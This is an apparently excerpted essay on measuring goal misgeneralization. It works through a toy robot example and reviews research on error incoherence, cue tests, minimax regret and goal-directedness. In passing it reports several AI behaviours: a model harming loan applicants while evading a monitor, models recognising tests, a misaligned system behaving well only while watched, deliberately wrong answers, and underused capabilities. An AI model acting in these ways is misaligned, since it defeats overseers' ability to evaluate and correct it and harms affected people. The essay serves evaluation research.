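A robot that picks bays at random is right a quarter of the time and scores −0.5 per parcel on average. A robot that stays put scores 0. The lamp robot and the misreading robot are always wrong, so they score −1, and the guessing robot scores −0.5. With the random robot as the baseline, the harm test therefore groups the misreading robot with the lamp robot. All three are harmful if the judge uses the idle robot as the baseline instead.

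The result also depends on how the designers define the reward. CoinRun gives no negative rewards, so no policy can score lower than one that does nothing. The agent that runs to the end of the level probably beats a random policy too, since it bumps into some coins on the way. The best-known case of goal misgeneralization would then pass the harm test.

A low score does show how bad the failure was. But it can't tell the judge where the next parcel will end up.

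### Consistent and scattered errors

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, ask whether very capable models will fail by systematically pursuing unintended goals or by acting in ways that further no goal. They give a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is the error of the model's average answer, and variance is how much individual answers scatter around that average. The paper's main measure, "error-incoherence", is the variance divided by the total error. It is 0 if the model always makes the same mistake and 1 if its errors cancel out on average.

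We can do one version of this calculation for the robots by writing the right answer as a 1 for the correct bay and a 0 for each of the others, writing the robot's choice in the same way, and adding up the squared differences. A wrong delivery has an error of 2. Given the same parcel and the same lamp position, the lamp robot always goes to the same wrong bay, so its bias term is 2 and its variance is 0. The misreading robot gets the same numbers. The guessing robot's average choice is 1/4 for each bay, which gives a bias term of (3/4)² + 3 × (1/4)² = 0.75. Its variance is also 0.75, so its error-incoherence is 0.5.

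This separates the guessing robot from the other two, but it doesn't separate a wrong goal from a consistent misreading. The forum post *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case* makes the same objection, that bias from a lack of ability differs from bias from a lack of propensity.

The measure can also make purposeful failures look scattered. Suppose the lamp robot obeys the label nine times out of ten and goes to the lamp the tenth time. Every one of its failures ends at the lamp, yet its error-incoherence is 0.9, because variance accounts for 0.18 of its total error of 0.2.

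Hägele and colleagues tested three models from 2025, Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini and o4-mini, as well as open models from the Qwen3 family with up to 32 billion parameters. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science and general knowledge, 500 software repairs, and questions about the models' own attitudes to things like being shut down. They collected at least 30 answers to each question. For the knowledge and science questions, they collected three answers with each of ten sets of worked examples in the prompt. For the software repairs, they recorded which unit tests each attempt passed.

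On all these tasks, error-incoherence was higher where models reasoned longer or took more actions. Models reason longer about harder questions, so Hägele and colleagues also split the answers to each question at the median length. The longer answers were about as accurate as the shorter ones, but their errors were clearly more scattered. In an extreme case, Sonnet 4 was asked about being disconnected and switched between the two possible answers on almost every attempt.

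The effect of a model's size was less clear. Larger Qwen3 models made fewer errors overall. Their error-incoherence fell with size on easy questions but stayed level or rose on the hardest general-knowledge questions, though this trend was rather noisy. The forum post calls the evidence on size mixed at best and notes that the Gemma 3 models' error-incoherence fell with size in four of the five groups of questions.

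Hägele and colleagues also trained small networks, with about 47,000 to 5 million parameters, to imitate a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical function. As the networks got larger, bias fell much faster than variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to show that models learn the right objective before they learn to pursue it reliably. But according to the forum post, the smaller networks clearly didn't have a different objective and just couldn't follow the path.

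The paper predicts that advanced AI's failures will look more like industrial accidents than the steady pursuit of a wrong goal. The forum post asks whether a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 should reassure anyone. Sohl-Dickstein, one of the paper's authors, replied that this does seem much better. He expects measured relationships between kinds of error to predict the failures of superintelligent systems better than thought experiments do. He may be right, but none of the paper's experiments test models after a shift that makes a proxy conflict with the intended goal, so they don't measure how that kind of failure changes with model size.

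Another reply from the paper's side conceded that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and suggested "cross-sample error-consistency" instead, which is different from consistency within a single run. A robot might pick a bay at random each morning and take all that day's parcels there. Its errors would vary from day to day, but anyone who saw it at noon could predict where it would go for the rest of the day.

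The split is most useful for deciding whether trying again will help. When Hägele and colleagues averaged up to 32 of o4-mini's answers to each science question, the variance fell in inverse proportion to the number of answers, while the bias stayed the same. A vote among several robots that occasionally misread a label, independently of one another, would usually pick the right bay. Voting wouldn't help the lamp robots, which would still choose the lamp, or the guessing robots, whose vote would still be a guess. It is also less useful for an agent whose actions can't be undone. *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes* adds that the variance covers at least three kinds of failure with different causes and fixes, so knowing only that errors are scattered isn't enough to know what to repair.

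### Changing one cue at a time

In a cue test, the judge changes one feature of the situation, keeps everything else the same, and records whether the behaviour changes too. Suppose each robot makes 100 deliveries, then repeats them three times. In the first repeat, the lamp is above a different wrong bay. In the second, the lamp is back in its original place, but each label has a different number. In the third, everything is as it was for the original deliveries.

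The lamp robot changes its destination 100 times when the lamp moves, the misreading robot changes its destination 100 times when the labels change, and neither does so in any other case. The guessing robot goes somewhere different about 75 times in every case, even when nothing has changed, which is why the judge needs that last comparison. The cue test therefore distinguishes all three robots without requiring anyone to decide whether the lamp robot *wants* to be at the lamp.

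*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* includes something close to a cue test. In one of its environments, a mouse looks for cheese that is usually in the top-left corner of a maze. The experimenters used 122 levels with the same walls and starting point, changing only the position of the cheese. Mice found the cheese in a larger share of positions if they had trained with more advanced methods, or on more levels where the cheese was away from the corner. But because only the cheese moved, the test can't show on its own what the less successful mice were following.

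A cue test can also predict unwanted behaviour whose motive is unclear. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* discusses a model that summarised loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The data rewarded the model for favouring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries in more critical language. A judge could swap the nationality on an otherwise identical application and see whether the tone changes. If it does, the judge can predict which applicant will get the next harsh summary, whether the model is planning to fool the monitor or has only picked up a reflex. (The paper expects a reflex, given how narrow the training was.)

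To find out which it is, one has to vary more cues, such as whether there is a monitor and what it penalises. The same paper suggests this kind of test for a dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is obviously sceptical, it has probably just learned that whining opens the door.

But testing more cues gradually reintroduces goals, at least as Dennett understands them. "It is after the lamp" summarises many cue tests and also predicts that the robot will go around a stack of boxes to reach it. A judge who refuses to say what the robot is after has to test separately whether it will go around the boxes.

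Changing one cue at a time can miss cues that are redundant with each other. Suppose that in training the label, the lamp and an open door all indicated the right bay, and a robot learned to go to whichever bay at least two of them indicate. Changing any one of them has no effect, so the judge may conclude that none of them matters. Changing two together reveals the rule, but with ten possible cues there are 45 pairs to try.

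Language models pose a more serious difficulty because changing one feature of a prompt may alter more than the judge intended. The researchers told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and found it very hard to get Gemini to drop the claim. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen didn't have the same effect. They think the plain statement changed what the model believed about itself, while the instruction to pretend only led it to play a role.

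The test itself may also be a cue. When the researchers showed Gemini 2.5 Pro prompts from an honesty test and asked what job the prompts' author probably had, it very often answered AI safety researcher or AI engineer. It rarely gave these answers for prompts from real applications. A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might respond to the same cue differently in the two settings.

### Falling short of the best possible score

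Regret is the difference between the score a policy gets and the best score that any policy could get in the same situation. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* defines it for a level θ and a reward R as

G(π; θ) = max over π′ of V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where V is the expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. Regret has an advantage over a raw score, because it doesn't blame a policy for missing cheese that nothing could reach. In the warehouse, the best possible score is 1 per parcel, so the lamp robot and the misreading robot each have a regret of 2, and the guessing robot has a regret of 1.5. Regret thus makes the same mistake as the harm test.

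The paper uses regret for training, not for diagnosis. In minimax regret training, an adversary looks for levels where the policy's regret is high, and the policy then trains on those levels. If the mouse ignores the cheese and runs to the corner, the adversary gives it more levels with the cheese away from the corner.

A small calculation with the paper's two theorems shows why this should help. Let the best score on a level be at most 1, and suppose that reaching the corner and reaching the cheese require different behaviour in 1% of the training levels. Ordinary training maximizes the average score, but in practice it stops at a nearly optimal policy, say one within 0.02 of the best average. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses at most 0.01 on average, so training may stop there. If the two goals conflict in 90% of later levels, and pursuing the proxy lowers the score by more than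 0.8 in each of those, the policy will lose more than 0.72 on average. A policy whose regret is within 0.02 of the minimum even on the adversary's worst levels will stay within 0.02 of the best average on the later levels, provided that the adversary could have chosen those levels too.

The adversaries in the experiments were less than ideal, but they usually helped. With ordinary training, the mouse misgeneralized until the goals conflicted in about 10% of the training levels, whereas regret-based training needed only 1%. In an easier maze, where the proxy was a dish that usually held the cheese, ordinary training also needed only 1%. The strongest method could edit levels as well as select them, and it was given the exact best score for each level. It worked in all three environments at every positive proportion tested, down to 1 level in 100,000.

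The same method did worse than ordinary training in the environment with keys and chests when it had to estimate the best possible scores from the highest ones the agent had achieved. In the levels with few chests, the agent rarely got a high score by chance, so the estimates were too low. This made the adversary less likely to select the levels where hoarding keys was a mistake.

The adversary needs no information about a proxy goal, but it does need levels that expose the conflict and a reward that is correct in them. The guarantee also covers every kind of failure, since a mouse that can't navigate has high regret too.

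But the paper's definition of goal misgeneralization relies on the proxy goal. It sorts levels by whether the best policies for the proxy are also best for the intended goal. The experiments also use the proxy score to check that a policy has kept its skill. Minimax regret can therefore help prevent goal misgeneralization without anyone naming the wrong goal, but regret alone can't identify a case of it.

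### Unused capabilities

Regret compares a policy with the best of all policies, including ones with abilities that it lacks. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, instead compare a model with what it could achieve if it fully used the capabilities it has:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of its capabilities − random score)

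A model that does as well as its capabilities allow scores 1, even if it does the task badly. A model that does as well as chance scores 0, and one that does worse scores below 0.

The lamp robot can read every label, so full use of its capabilities would earn it 1 point per parcel. Its goal-directedness is (−1 + 0.5) / (1 + 0.5), or about −0.33. The misreading robot already delivers as well as its reading allows, so there is no sign that it has unused capabilities. Goal-directedness therefore distinguishes the two robots, which the harm test and regret couldn't do.

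Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic on stacking toy blocks in a text environment, with three, four or five blocks at a time. In one task, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. The blocks were between 5 and 10 cm high, and the model could measure each one any number of times, but the readings were noisy. The experimenters also tested how well each model could estimate the height of a single block, then simulated the towers it would build if it measured that well throughout.

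Two blocks picked at random make a tower of 15 cm on average. If a model measures well enough to build a 17 cm tower but builds a 16 cm one, its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model that measures only well enough to build a 16 cm tower gets the full score of 1 for the same result.

Most of the models did not fully use their capabilities. All of them took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably measure again, and continued without doing so. Gemini 2.0 Flash did somewhat better when told to "really go for it", but still fell short of its capabilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and the models ranked in roughly the same order across tasks.

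These results depend on the model being able to work out how the smaller tasks fit together. Otherwise a low score might only reflect bad planning. Everitt and colleagues checked the logs and found that the models nearly always worked this out, though some needed prompting to consider more than their first arrangement of the blocks. The measure also assumes that a small task needs less goal-directedness than a large one. If a model is careless in both, the measure will underestimate what it can do.

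The measure's main limitation for classifying failures is that it covers only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring too soon may also be trying to keep its answer short, which its training may have encouraged, or it may have no other goal. In both cases the capability goes unused, but only a model that has the goal of being brief would measure more if measuring took fewer words. Everitt and colleagues say that measuring such other goals directly would also be valuable.

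### Predicting the next failure

The distinction between capability and goal misgeneralization is useful if it helps predict the next failure, how severe it will be, and whether greater competence will make it worse. This is what the substitutes show about the robots:

| Measurement | Lamp robot | Misreading robot | Guessing robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average score (random −0.5, idle 0) | −1 | −1 | −0.5 |
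| Share of error that is variance | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Destination changes when the lamp moves | Always | Never | 75% of the time |
| Destination changes when the label changes | Never | Always | 75% of the time |
| Regret | 2 | 2 | 1.5 |
| Average score once it can read the labels | −1 | 1 | 1 |

The cue tests are the best guide to where the next parcel will go. The score and the regret indicate how much harm a failure does, but only in situations like the ones the judge has measured. If the wrong bay is one day a furnace, the robot that follows the lamp will do far more damage than its average suggests. A judge who knows that it follows the lamp can predict this, but not from its regret alone.

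None of the four measurements alone shows whether greater competence makes the failure worse. To find out, the judge has to improve a capability and measure again, as in the last row. The result depends on which capability improves. If all three robots learn to drive twice as fast, they all do twice as much damage per hour. If they all learn to read the new labels, only the lamp robot continues to fail, because it could already read them. This test draws on Ngo and colleagues' argument, and the judge can run it without saying what the robots want.

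A judge who combines the substitutes can mostly do without the distinction, provided that the judge can change one thing at a time and there is a failure to measure. But a system with the wrong goal may not fail during testing. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* warns that good behaviour becomes a weaker sign of alignment as systems become more capable, because behaving well may serve a misaligned system's own ends. Such a system would show no harm, error or regret during testing. A cue test that varies how obvious the testing is might still expose it, as long as the system doesn't recognise the less obvious versions as tests too.

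To investigate why Gemma gave wrong letters, a judge could remove the instruction to answer with one letter. If Gemma then openly refuses, the wrong letter was probably a compromise. The judge could also ask it to give a wrong answer in a harmless quiz and say nothing else. If it can do that, it probably could have left out the explanation it added to its wrong letters. Neither test would fully settle what Gemma wanted. But if it gives correct letters when the prompt doesn't mention a weapon, the judge can expect wrong ones when the prompt does.
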